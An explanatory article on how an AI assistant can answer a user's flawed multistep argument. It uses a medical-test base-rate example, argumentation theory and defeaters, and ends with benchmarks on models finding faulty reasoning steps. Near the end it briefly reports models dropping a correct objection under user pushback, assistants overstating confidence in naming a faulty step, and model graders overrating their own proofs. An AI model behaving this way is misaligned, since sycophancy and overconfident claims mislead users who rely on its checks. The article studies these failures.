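# How an AI assistant should respond to a user's flawed multistep argument

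## What makes a multistep argument flawed, and how can one reply to it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. People use them to look things up and to check their own reasoning. A user may lay out an argument that goes in several steps from a test result to a medical decision, for example, and ask whether it holds. If one step is wrong, the assistant can point it out, argue against the conclusion, or ask questions that lead the user to re-examine the argument. Which of these it should do depends partly on logic and partly on how people respond to correction.

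The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The move from premises to conclusion is an inference. The encyclopedia's *Informal Logic* describes longer arguments as running from initial premises to intermediate conclusions, which then serve as premises for further conclusions, until they reach a main conclusion. A step is any single premise or inference in such a chain.

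An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish live in trees; the salmon is a fish; so the salmon lives in trees" is valid but not sound. In most reasoning outside mathematics, the premises make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. New information can remove that support, which cannot happen with a valid argument. Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, therefore uses looser tests. The premises must be acceptable, and the conclusion must follow from them strongly enough for the purpose at hand.

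### A test result and a decision

Suppose a user writes this to an assistant:

1. One in 100 people like me has a certain disease.
2. The test flags 90% of the people who are ill and 9% of the people who are healthy.
3. The test flagged me.
4. So I am 90% likely to be ill.
5. Treatment is worth its side effects if I am more likely ill than not.
6. So I should start treatment now.

Among 1,000 people like the user, 10 are ill, and the test flags 9 of them. The other 990 are healthy, and the test flags 9% of them, or about 89. So about 98 people are flagged and 9 of them are ill, which is about 9%, so step 4 is wrong by a factor of ten.

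The figures are the ones that *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a paper on how doctors interpret test results, uses for a mammogram. It reaches the same answer by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(ill, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The numerator is the share of all people who are both ill and flagged. The denominator adds the healthy people whom the test flags by mistake. The user has swapped two proportions. Both count the same 9 people, but the test flags 9 out of 10 ill people, while only 9 out of 98 flagged people are ill. The flag is informative because it is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy. It therefore multiplies the odds of illness by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is still low because the odds started very low.

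There is no reason to think this user is unusually careless. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that physicians' estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram ranged from 1% to 90%, and that he got the same result when he tested 160 gynecologists in 2007.

Step 5 is a different kind of step, a value judgement. It weighs the side effects of a treatment against the harm of an untreated illness, and no count of patients could show it to be false. A person might accept a mild pill for a deadly disease at a 5% chance of illness, but want a 95% chance before accepting a harsh treatment for a mild disease. An assistant can supply relevant facts, such as how often the side effects occur, but the choice of threshold belongs to the user, who has to live with the outcome. Step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5 if one grants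 the unstated premise that waiting has no benefit. That premise would be fair for someone who really was 90% likely to be ill, so the fault is in step 4.

### How a step can fail

The simplest flaw is a false premise, and step 1 could easily have been one. If the user took the test because of symptoms, "people like me" should mean people with those symptoms, and more of them may be ill. With this test's error rates, a positive result makes illness more likely than not if more than one in 11 of the comparison group has the disease, so a mistake in step 1 could reverse the conclusion. False premises can also be hard to notice in the middle of a long argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that without college you won't get a degree, without a degree you won't get a good job, and without a good job you won't enjoy life. The first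 claim is fine, but the second and third are weak.

An argument may also be missing a premise. "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer" depends on the unstated premise that George is not very strong. Filling such gaps takes interpretation, and logicians usually appeal to a principle of charity, which favors the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. But some philosophers of argument warn that too much charity becomes "logical paternalism". An assistant that quietly repairs a user's argument and then answers the repaired version is no longer addressing what the user thinks.

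An inference can fail even when every premise is true, as in step 4, but the failure can be hard to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1981 that fitting an argument to a valid form shows that it is valid, but failing to find such a form proves nothing, because a better translation of the ordinary words might reveal one. The count of 1,000 people does prove that step 4 doesn't follow, because it describes a situation in which steps 1 to 3 are all true and step 4 is false, and no translation can make such an inference valid.

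An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning between steps, which logicians call equivocation. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that life's end is death and that life's end is happiness, and the conclusion is that death and happiness are the same thing. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. A user could have reached step 4 through the same mistake, using the sentence "the test is 90% accurate". This is true if it means that the test catches 90% of people who are ill, but the conclusion follows only if it means that 90% of the people the test flags are ill, which is false.

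These kinds of flaw are less distinct than a list suggests. One school of informal logic treats every gap in an inference as an unstated premise of the form "if these premises, then this conclusion". Step 4 then becomes a valid inference from a false premise. The arithmetic is the same under either description, but an assistant has to pick the one that the user will recognize. A few bad arguments have no faulty step of any of these kinds. In a circular argument, the premise may be true and the conclusion may follow from it, but the premise only restates the conclusion and so gives no reason to believe it.

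### Tools for taking an argument apart

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin built a model of argument on the different types of answer people give to "What have you got to go on?" and "How do you get there?" In his example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The answer to the first question is that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is the grounds for the claim (Toulmin originally called this data). The answer to the second is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject, which is the warrant, the general rule that justifies the step from grounds to claim.

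The model has three further parts, which *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains with the same example. Backing is the reason to trust the warrant, here the nationality statutes. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks the strength of the step. The third part is the exceptions, for instance that Harry's parents were aliens. Toulmin called these exceptions "rebuttals", which is confusing because later writers use that word for an argument against the conclusion.

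In step 4 the claim is "I am 90% likely to be ill" and the grounds are steps 1 to 3. The user never states the warrant. An obvious candidate is that if a test flags 90% of the people who have a disease, then anyone it flags is 90% likely to have it. This rule doesn't use step 1, which is a reason to doubt it. Because the rule is general, one can also try it on other cases. If half the group is ill, the same test gives a flagged person about a 91% chance of being ill, so the rule looks accurate. If only one person in 1,000 is ill, the chance is about 1%. The rule is easy to keep believing because it works well for common conditions, even though it fails badly for rare ones.

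That candidate is still a guess about how the user reasoned. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a warrant is a rule of inference, not a hidden premise, and that several different rules can license the same step. Take the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, or anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing, and there may be no fact about which one the speaker had in mind. The user may also have used a different rule. Someone who reads "9% of the healthy" as "this test is wrong 9% of the time" will subtract 9 from 100, get 91%, and round down. Correcting the first rule would then not address the user's mistake, but the assistant could find out how the user reasoned by asking "How do you get there?"

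Critics of Toulmin object that in practice nobody can tell grounds from warrants. Hitchcock tried to do so in 50 arguments from a random sample of scholarly books and had trouble with only one. His result is modest evidence against the objection, because he was defending the model and judging his own sample.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton paired recurring patterns of everyday argument, which he called argumentation schemes, with short lists of critical questions for the listener to ask. In the argument from sign, for example, someone concludes that Bob has the measles because he is covered with red spots. Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, quotes the two questions for this scheme: How strong is the correlation between the sign and the thing it signifies? Would some other event account for the sign more reliably?

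A flag from a medical test is a sign of illness, so both questions apply to our user. The first may not help, since the user can answer "90%" and keep the same conclusion. The second exposes the flaw, because about 89 of every 98 flags are false alarms.

Steps 5 and 6 fit a different scheme, practical reasoning, which runs from a goal and a means of reaching it to the conclusion that one should act. *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (Walton and Godden, 2005) lists five questions for this scheme: whether there are other means, whether this one is the best, whether it is possible, what side effects it has, and whether it conflicts with other goals. Asking whether immediate treatment is the best option raises an obvious alternative, repeating the test first. The result would be worth having before treatment starts because, if the second test's errors are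 independent of the first's, another positive result would raise the chance of illness to just over 50%, and a negative one would bring it back to about 1%.

These lists of critical questions are good at finding a fault in an argument but much worse at showing that there is none. Blair complained that Walton never explains where the questions come from or how anyone could know that a list is complete. Walton and Godden themselves accept that an argument may survive every critical question and still be weak for some other reason. Lumer (2022) is harsher. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, he tests the schemes by whether they lead people to justified beliefs, and concludes that many of them are fallacious by that standard.

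Researchers have used both tools to study language models. In one of the 46 tasks in *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), the model must choose the right warrant for a claim from two options. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 critical questions with human annotations and uses them to test how well 11 models write their own.

### Three replies to the same argument

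A locating reply names the faulty step and says what is wrong with it:

> Step 4 doesn't follow, because the 90% in step 2 is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and you need the share of flagged people who are ill. Out of 1,000 people like you, the test flags 9 who are ill and about 89 who are healthy, so your chance of being ill is about 9%.

A disputing reply gives reasons or evidence against the conclusion itself:

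> I wouldn't start treatment now. About ten in eleven people like you who test positive are healthy, and treatment would give them side effects without any benefit. You would know much more after a second test.

A questioning reply asks about the reasoning and leaves the user to find the fault:

> Suppose 1,000 people like you take this test. How many of them are ill, and how many of those test positive? How many of the healthy people test positive? Of everyone who tests positive, what share is ill?

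The locating reply undercuts the argument by showing that its reasons don't support the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. The disputing reply rebuts the argument by offering reasons to think the conclusion is false. The sample locating reply doesn't discuss treatment, so a user who accepts it might still have another reason to start.

The disputing reply leaves out where the 90% came from, so a user could take the advice and still make the same mistake with the next test result. It also comes closest to intruding on step 5, because "I wouldn't start" implies a view about how much the side effects matter. The assistant can avoid this by arguing from the user's own threshold and saying, "You said more likely than not, and 9% is well below that."

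Walton and Godden point out that the same critical question can be a neutral probe or an objection in disguise. "How did you get from the test's 90% to your own 90%?" is a probe, because the user has to answer it but the assistant has asserted nothing. An assistant that asks "Haven't you forgotten the healthy people?" is asserting that the user has forgotten them, and Walton and Godden hold that whoever asks such a question takes on a burden of proof. This second question is a locating reply phrased as a question. The sample above falls somewhere between the two. It never states that anything is wrong, but only someone who already knew where the fault lay would have asked those questions in that order.

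In ordinary conversation, an assistant would probably combine all three by pointing to step 4, commenting briefly on the decision and asking the user to check the count. Separating them is still useful, because an experiment on combined replies cannot show which part caused the effect.

### Truth and the user's own judgement

One could want two things from any of these replies. The first is that the user ends up with truer beliefs, in this case about the chance of being ill. The second is epistemic autonomy, which means that the user forms and revises those beliefs by assessing the reasons themselves.

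Philosophers have long claimed that argument improves people's beliefs and respects their autonomy, but they have also doubted both claims. Exchanging reasons can weed out badly supported beliefs, but a seductive bad argument can also talk someone out of a true one. Rational argument seems to respect people's autonomy because it lets them make up their own minds, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors, including Robert Nozick, think argument aimed at persuasion may infringe it. This objection could apply even to a reply that locates the flawed step and gets the arithmetic right.

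The two aims, truth and autonomy, often go together. A user who sees for themselves why the answer is 9 in 98 has a true belief and a good reason for it. But suppose the user has the pills on the table and trusts the assistant completely. If the assistant says "Your chance is about 9%, not 90%", the user accepts the correction without looking at the reason, which does little for their autonomy. If the assistant only asks questions, the user makes the judgement themselves but might not find the error. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which average performance on problems of this kind was about 4% when the numbers were given as probabilities and about 24% when they were given as counts of people. Nobody prompted those people with helpful questions, so the figures probably understate how well our user would do. Even so, there is a real chance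 that the user thinks carefully, arrives at 90% again, and takes the first pill.

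## What does a faulty step show about the conclusion?

A user who takes the pill because of a bad calculation may still be ill. Of the 98 people in 1,000 whom the test flags, 9 have the disease and 89 don't, and all 98 could write out the same six steps with the same mistake in step 4. The mistake therefore doesn't show which of them are ill. Pointing it out removes one reason to think the user is ill, and what they should believe after that depends on their other reasons.

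### Undercutting and rebutting

Reasoning is defeasible if new information, called a defeater, can remove its support while every premise stays true. The American philosopher John Pollock worked out the usual account of defeaters, and his *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the two kinds with an example. Someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to stop treating Herbert's word as evidence. Simon doesn't deny that Herbert said it, and he gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

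After Simon has spoken, it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white. The support for that belief comes entirely from the swans the person has seen, and Simon has only removed an obstacle to holding it.

When two arguments rebut each other, each is a reason against the other. Pollock imagines two people in a windowless room who hear from one reliable witness that it is raining and from an equally reliable witness that it is not. He thinks they should form no belief about the weather. A reply that disputes the user's conclusion can leave the user in the same position, with an argument on each side and no way to choose. Undercutting works in only one direction, as when Herbert's statement about swans gives no reason to doubt the charge that he is incompetent.

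Neither kind covers the simplest complaint about an argument, that a premise is false. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes a formal framework for building systems that weigh arguments, and it adds this attack, called undermining. One of its examples contains all three kinds of attack. Someone believes that John was in Holland Park one morning, and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. Jan then says that he met John in Amsterdam at about that time, which undermines the premise about the park. If the believer had actually seen John in the park, that premise is the conclusion of a smaller argument, and Jan's statement rebuts it. Later, John turns out to be a suspect in a robbery in the park, and Jan turns out to be his friend. Witnesses with a reason to lie are unreliable, so this undercuts the step from Jan's word to John's being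 in Amsterdam.

In ASPIC+, no one can attack a deductively valid inference, or grant its premises and still attack its conclusion. Any reason to doubt the conclusion must count against one of the premises. The framework also lets users rank arguments by strength. A rebuttal or an attack on a premise fails against a stronger argument, but an undercut succeeds regardless of its target's rank.

A locating reply undermines the argument if it identifies a false premise and undercuts it if it identifies a bad inference. Either way, the conclusion could still be true, so "undercutting" in a looser sense covers both. A disputing reply rebuts the conclusion. A questioning reply doesn't challenge the argument until the user answers. When the user works out "9 out of 98", the user has produced the defeater.

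A single reply can also rebut one step while only removing the support for another. "The 90% is the share of ill people whom the test flags" undercuts step 4 but leaves the true figure open. "Your chance is about 9%" rebuts step 4, which is an intermediate conclusion. Either reply removes the support for step 6, the decision to start treatment, but neither gives a reason against treatment that would hold whatever the user's threshold was.

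### Why a bad argument doesn't refute its conclusion

Inferring that a conclusion is false because someone has argued for it badly is a fallacy, which logicians call the argument from fallacy. For example, "All fish live in trees, and everything that lives in trees has gills, so all fish have gills" has two false premises and a true conclusion. The fallacy has the form "If this argument is sound, its conclusion is true; the argument is not sound; so the conclusion is false." The mistake is easy to see in another argument of the same form, "If it is a salmon, it is a fish; it is not a salmon; so it is not a fish."

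In Pollock's theory, a conclusion is justified if at least one undefeated argument supports it, so defeating one argument leaves the conclusion unjustified only if no other undefeated argument supports it. Even then, calling the conclusion false requires a separate reason.

The test result shows how a conclusion can gain support while the argument for it remains faulty. Suppose a second test, with independent errors, is also positive. The odds of illness rise from 10:99 to 100:99, a chance of about 50.3%, which just passes the user's own threshold in step 5, "more likely ill than not". There is now some support for starting treatment, although step 4 is still wrong. An assistant that had said "your reasoning is wrong, so you don't need treatment" would have to revise its answer, while "step 4 doesn't follow" would still be correct.

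The figure depends heavily on whether the two tests' errors are independent. If a lasting feature of the user's body caused the first false positive, it would probably cause another on the second test, so the repeat would add little evidence.

A bad argument counts a little against its conclusion in one situation. If an expert with years to prepare and a strong motive to succeed can offer only a weak argument, perhaps no strong one exists. A user who asks an assistant to check their reasoning is rarely in that position.

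### How far the conclusion falls

The loss can be put in numbers. Let *a* be the chance that every step of the argument holds, and let *r* be the chance that the conclusion C is true anyway if at least one step fails. Then

P(C) = a + (1 − a)r

If every step holds, C is true, which contributes *a* to the probability of C. If some step fails, which has probability 1 − *a*, C is still true with probability *r*.

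If an argument has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The argument therefore has a 40% chance of failing, even though each step looks safe. If the conclusion has a 30% chance of being true when the argument fails, its overall probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.3, or about 72%.

If the assistant shows that one of the ten steps is wrong, *a* is zero and P(C) falls to *r*, which is 30%. A user who commits the argument from fallacy would instead lower P(C) to zero. If *r* were 70%, P(C) would fall only from 88% to 70%. The argument alone can't be used to work out *r*, because *r* depends on everything else that bears on the question. In the test example, *r* for the claim "I am ill" is 9%, and finding it took a separate count.

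This calculation rests on three assumptions. First, an inference that makes its conclusion merely probable "holds" only if the conclusion it draws from true premises is in fact true in this case. Second, *r* is the chance of C once a step has failed, which may differ from its chance before anyone heard the argument. Third, multiplying the ten figures requires the steps to be independent, which they often aren't. If all ten came from the same book and either all held or all failed, *a* would be 95%. If no two could fail together, *a* would be 50%. With r = 0.3, P(C) could therefore be anywhere from 65% to about 97%.

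It is easy to overlook that an argument's length can weaken it. The "weakest link" rule in ASPIC+ ranks arguments about matters of fact by their least certain element. Under that rule, an argument with ten steps that are each 95% likely to be true is as strong as an argument with one such step, even though the ten steps have only about a 60% chance of all being true if they are independent. Pollock discusses an extreme case, the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, "this one will lose" is nearly certain for each ticket, but the million claims can't all be true, because one ticket has to win.

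The same arithmetic helps the assistant guess which step is faulty. Suppose an argument has three independent steps that are 99%, 95% and 70% likely to hold, and the assistant learns that at least one has failed. Beforehand, the chance that all three held was 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.658, so the chance of at least one failure was about 0.342. The chance that the 70% step failed is now 0.30 ÷ 0.342, or about 88%. For the 95% step it is about 15%, and for the 99% step about 3%. These add up to more than 100% because more than one step can fail.

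This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that learning of a failure gives no clue to where it is. If we learn of the failure because the conclusion is false, the calculation also assumes that the conclusion was equally likely to be true whichever step failed. The result also depends on accurate ratings, and a fault can easily go unnoticed in a step that looks too obvious to check. If the step rated at 99% really deserved 80%, the suspect's share would fall from 88% to 64%.

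### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the flaw

A person can know that some step has failed without knowing which. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. He reasoned that to reach a wall, a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so the runner never arrives. People had seen runners arrive, so they rejected the conclusion at once, and Diogenes the Cynic is said to have replied by walking about.

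The fault took much longer to find. Aristotle argued that the distance is only potentially divisible into infinitely many parts. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians defined infinite sums precisely. Under their definition, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1, so infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one. Some philosophers still dispute whether that explains how anyone could finish an endless series of tasks. So for more than two thousand years, people were right to reject Zeno's conclusion without agreeing on what his mistake was. But if they had all stopped at Diogenes' reply, they would have missed out on the mathematics of the infinite, which is worth having.

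The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued the same way against scepticism. A sceptic uses general principles about knowledge to argue that nobody can know that a pencil exists. Moore answered that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, so at least one of the sceptic's principles had to be false. Both arguments are valid, and both rely on the premise that the sceptic's principles are incompatible with knowing that the pencil exists. Moore and the sceptic disagree about which to give up, and Moore thought it absurd to be more certain of a philosophical principle than of the pencil's existence.

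Philosophers call something a Moorean fact if people know it better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Thomas Kelly asked in 2005 whether a sceptic could ever win against such facts. He defended the view that when a judgement about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, one should keep the judgement and drop the principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes both this rule and the older claim that common sense is simply more plausible than philosophy. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's critique fails. He appeals to the old puzzle that we need a test of knowledge to pick out what we know, but need examples of knowledge to check the test. The critics have a point about common sense in general, since it once seemed obvious that the earth stands still.

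Numbers help to show when Moore's move is reasonable. Judge the steps on their own and get *a*. Judge the conclusion on everything except this argument and get *c*. If the steps entail the conclusion, then one combination is impossible, that all the steps hold and the conclusion is false. Treat the two judgements as independent, strike out that combination, and rescale what is left:

P(C) = c ÷ (1 − a(1 − c))

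With the three steps at 99%, 95% and 70%, *a* is about 66%. If the conclusion had a 1% chance before, the argument raises it only to about 3%. A failed step is much more likely than a true conclusion, even if nobody can find the failure.

But anyone can make Moore's move, including a user the assistant has just corrected. "A 90% test can't leave me with a 9% chance," the user might say, "so there must be a trick in your count." Suppose they give the 9% answer one chance in 100 of being right, but think it 99.9% likely that every step in the count of 1,000 people is correct. By the same formula, they should then be about 91% confident in the answer they found absurd. A feeling of certainty can outweigh a long argument with a doubtful step, but it shouldn't outweigh a few lines of arithmetic that the user can check.

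### The charge of dogmatism

Refusing an argument because one already knows better sounds like dogmatism, and the philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to license it. He presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, and Gilbert Harman put it into print the next year. Applied to a parked car, it goes like this:

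1. I know that my car is in the car park.
2. So I know that any evidence that it is elsewhere is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I can disregard any such evidence that turns up from now on.

Then my reliable colleague Doug says that he saw a car just like mine on a tow truck. According to step 4, I can ignore him, the phone call from the towing company, and even the empty space where I parked. Each step looks harmless, but the argument has gone wrong somewhere.

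Harman answered that new evidence can change what one knows. I know where my car is before Doug speaks, but afterward I may no longer know it, and then I have no right to call his report misleading. The philosopher Roy Sorensen added that some "if" statements are useless for drawing conclusions. Someone who says "If Mary comes to the party, I'll dance in the street in my underwear" is telling you that Mary isn't coming. If she does come, you should drop the statement rather than expect a dance. "If Doug reports that my car is gone, his report is misleading" is the same kind of statement.

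Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, find nothing wrong with Harman's account of what to do once Doug has spoken. They object that, before he speaks, it leaves me claiming to know that all possible evidence against me is misleading, merely because I know where I parked. They trace this problem to the principle that people know whatever they properly deduce from what they know. An assistant can follow Harman's advice without settling that dispute. After reading a user's argument, it should reconsider how sure it is and keep its earlier view only if the argument is too weak to undermine it.

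Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatic conclusion that Harman tried to avoid. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) summarises his 2018 book, which argues that a person can know something controversial even after spending time on an argument against it, finding every step compelling, and failing to find a flaw. He reasons that people should act on what they know, so someone who knows that the argument is misleading should not let it lower their confidence, and therefore should not be open-minded towards it. He applies this to arguments about vaccination and global warming as well as to Zeno's. He also thinks that amateurs can often hold their beliefs more firmly than experts, because it is no surprise when an amateur fails to see through a clever argument.

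The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar view from experience. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, who each had an overwhelming case for theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he deferred to the professors.

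Alexander adds that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. The calculation is the same as for the medical test. If a conclusion has a 1% chance of being true, and an argument for it looks flawless to someone 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 9% of the time when it is false, then a flawless-looking argument raises the 1% to about 9%. If arguments look flawless to that person 90% of the time in both cases, it stays at 1%. How much an argument should move people therefore depends on how well they can judge arguments in that field, which is a better question to ask than whether they can find the flaw.

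It also exposes a weakness in Fantl's claim about amateurs, one raised by a reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who can't judge arguments against their belief probably can't judge the arguments for it either. The reviewer imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing and meet the same apparently flawless argument against it. The expert is more surprised and loses the knowledge. On Fantl's view the novice would keep it, even while watching the expert give up the belief, and that can't be right. The reviewer thinks amateurs keep their knowledge only when they have reason to believe that experts have examined and rejected the argument. Alexander's solution fits this view better than Fantl's, since he trusted the archaeologists and not his own sense of what was obvious. Fantl does allow that an amateur who learns that the experts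 are stumped may lose the knowledge.

The reviewer also warns that people will misuse the advice. If historians are about to testify on television that Washington was not the first US president, a viewer who follows Fantl should change the channel before the testimony can destroy what they know. Fantl replies to the general worry about misuse that a true rule can be dangerous to people who misapply it. Pulling the trigger of an empty gun is safe, even though people have been wrong about which guns were empty. This is logically fair, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the gun is loaded, and Fantl acknowledges that his book contains little on how to recognize knowledge. Alexander admits a different drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up as cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes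 is wrong.

### What an assistant can truthfully say

An assistant can't change the channel, because the user has asked it to check the argument. Suppose the argument is in Velikovsky's style and concludes that historians date much of ancient Egypt several centuries too early. The assistant doubts the conclusion and can't find the fault. It could truthfully reply:

> I think this conclusion is wrong, because radiocarbon dates for Egyptian objects fit the usual chronology much better than yours. If your steps entail it, at least one of them must be false, but I haven't found which. I most suspect step 3, because it assumes that two texts describe the same event, but I can't prove that it's false.

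This reply disputes the conclusion and guesses where the error is, and each sentence needs its own support. The first needs evidence against the conclusion. If the assistant knows only that historians reject theories of this kind, it should say that instead, and the user can decide how much weight to give the historians' verdict.

A false conclusion proves that a step is faulty only when the steps entail the conclusion. In a group where half the people are ill, someone whom the test flags has about a 91% chance of being ill, and is right to say so. About one in eleven of the people flagged will turn out to be healthy, even though they made no mistake. Pollock would call the evidence that they are healthy a rebutting defeater, because it counts against the conclusion without refuting any premise. An assistant has no grounds to tell such a person "there must be an error in your reasoning" or,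 more vaguely, "there are some problems with your argument".

An assistant's reply can also mislead the user about how open the assistant is to persuasion. Fantl thinks that people who have already made up their minds must either put a believer off by admitting that nothing will move them or deceive the believer by acting as though they might be persuaded. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that such conversations can be fruitful without any deception that matters. Fantl concedes much of this and says that it is easier when someone has come for advice, as users of an assistant usually have. So the assistant can honestly say "I doubt this, but let's go through it" if it is willing to do that, but it would be dishonest to say "What a promising idea, let's see where it leads" if it has already ruled the idea out.

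Even in the three-step example, where the weak step stands out and all the assumptions hold, an assistant that said "step 3 is wrong" would be mistaken about one time in eight, and the user would then try to repair a sound step. Assistants will often be tempted to name a faulty step anyway, because it makes a correction sound more competent.

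## Can current models find the faulty step and stand by it?

Researchers can measure how often a model finds the faulty step in an argument. They have experts mark the first wrong step in a worked solution, then ask the model to name that step or report that every step is sound. They use the first error because later steps often fail only as a result of it, just as the decision to start treatment in step 6 failed because of step 4.

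A model can go wrong by missing a fault, by objecting to a sound argument, or by finding a real fault and then dropping its objection when the user pushes back. The strongest models now find errors well when asked to look for them, but they are less reliable when the user takes the argument for granted and asks for something else.

### Finding the first error

In an early test, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2024), Gladys Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step answers to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best model they tried, located the mistake only about half the time, although models could often fix a mistake when told where it was. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, covers harder mathematics, with 3,400 expert-labelled solutions. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy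 on faulty solutions (*a*) and accuracy on sound ones (*b*), 2ab ÷ (a + b). The score is low if either accuracy is low, and a model that approves every solution scores zero because *a* = 0. GPT-4o scored about 62 out of 100, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about 88.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on mathematics, and compares three models as graders of whole proofs from the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 earned 47% of the points after human review. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47%, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66%. GPT-5.4's proofs were almost all correct and earned 95%, and all three graders came within one percentage point of that score. So the two weaker graders mostly erred by missing flaws, with little sign that they marked down correct work.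 GPT-5.4's agreement with the humans may look better than it is, because the humans were reviewing grades that a jury of the same three models had proposed.

Finding an error is easier with a correct solution at hand. To find the first error in a model's failed attempt, *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model the problem, the attempt and a human-written solution. The model checks each step against the solution, lists the doubtful steps by number, and writes a single step to replace the first of them. It then continues from the replacement.

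They tried this with a small model on 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed 128 times each. When the model continued from its bad step, about 0.07% of new attempts succeeded, and starting again from just before that step did no better. With the replacement step, 1.56% succeeded, about 22 times as many. When the model had to find and replace the error without the human solution, the rate fell to 0.17%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having the human solution to compare with, though these figures measure successful attempts and don't directly show how often the model picked the right step.

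A user's argument doesn't come with a reference solution, but the assistant can sometimes make one. For the medical test, the count of 1,000 people serves as the reference, and comparing it with the user's reasoning shows that the two diverge at step 4. Making a reference solution is much harder for an argument about the dates of ancient Egypt. A reference solution can also mislead, because a user's reasoning may differ from it and still be valid.

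### Fallacies in ordinary language

The ArgBench tests by Ajjour and colleagues include everyday arguments, on which results were uneven. GPT-4.1 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B were good at spotting ad hominem attacks, which target the person instead of the argument. Both scored about 0.87 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

Naming the type of fallacy was harder. With 13 types to choose from, the best of three open models scored 0.51. When the models had to mark where in an election debate a fallacy occurred and say which of seven types it was, none scored above 0.13. A passage counted only if the model marked exactly the same words as the annotators, so some of the failures were nearly correct.

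Some of the labels are also debatable. One item is an argument that there must be objective rights and wrongs, supported by a question about torturing babies for fun. The annotators labeled it an appeal to emotion, while Llama labeled it a false dilemma because it ignores other accounts of morality. A philosopher could defend Llama's answer. A user would learn more from that explanation than from either label.

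The 13-type task can't reveal false alarms because the model must name the fallacy in each sentence and can't answer "none." An assistant trained on such examples might find fallacies even in sound arguments.

Step-by-step reasoning often hurt performance here, though it helps a lot in mathematics. GPT-4.1's average on the argument reasoning tasks fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3 32B got stuck weighing one label against another, and in 78% of cases it reached its output limit before answering. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was the strongest model in the benchmark, so current assistants probably do better on all of this.

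### Proving what is false

In these tests, someone tells the model to look for a fault. But a user with a flawed argument may ask for help finishing it, and then the assistant has to notice the fault unprompted.

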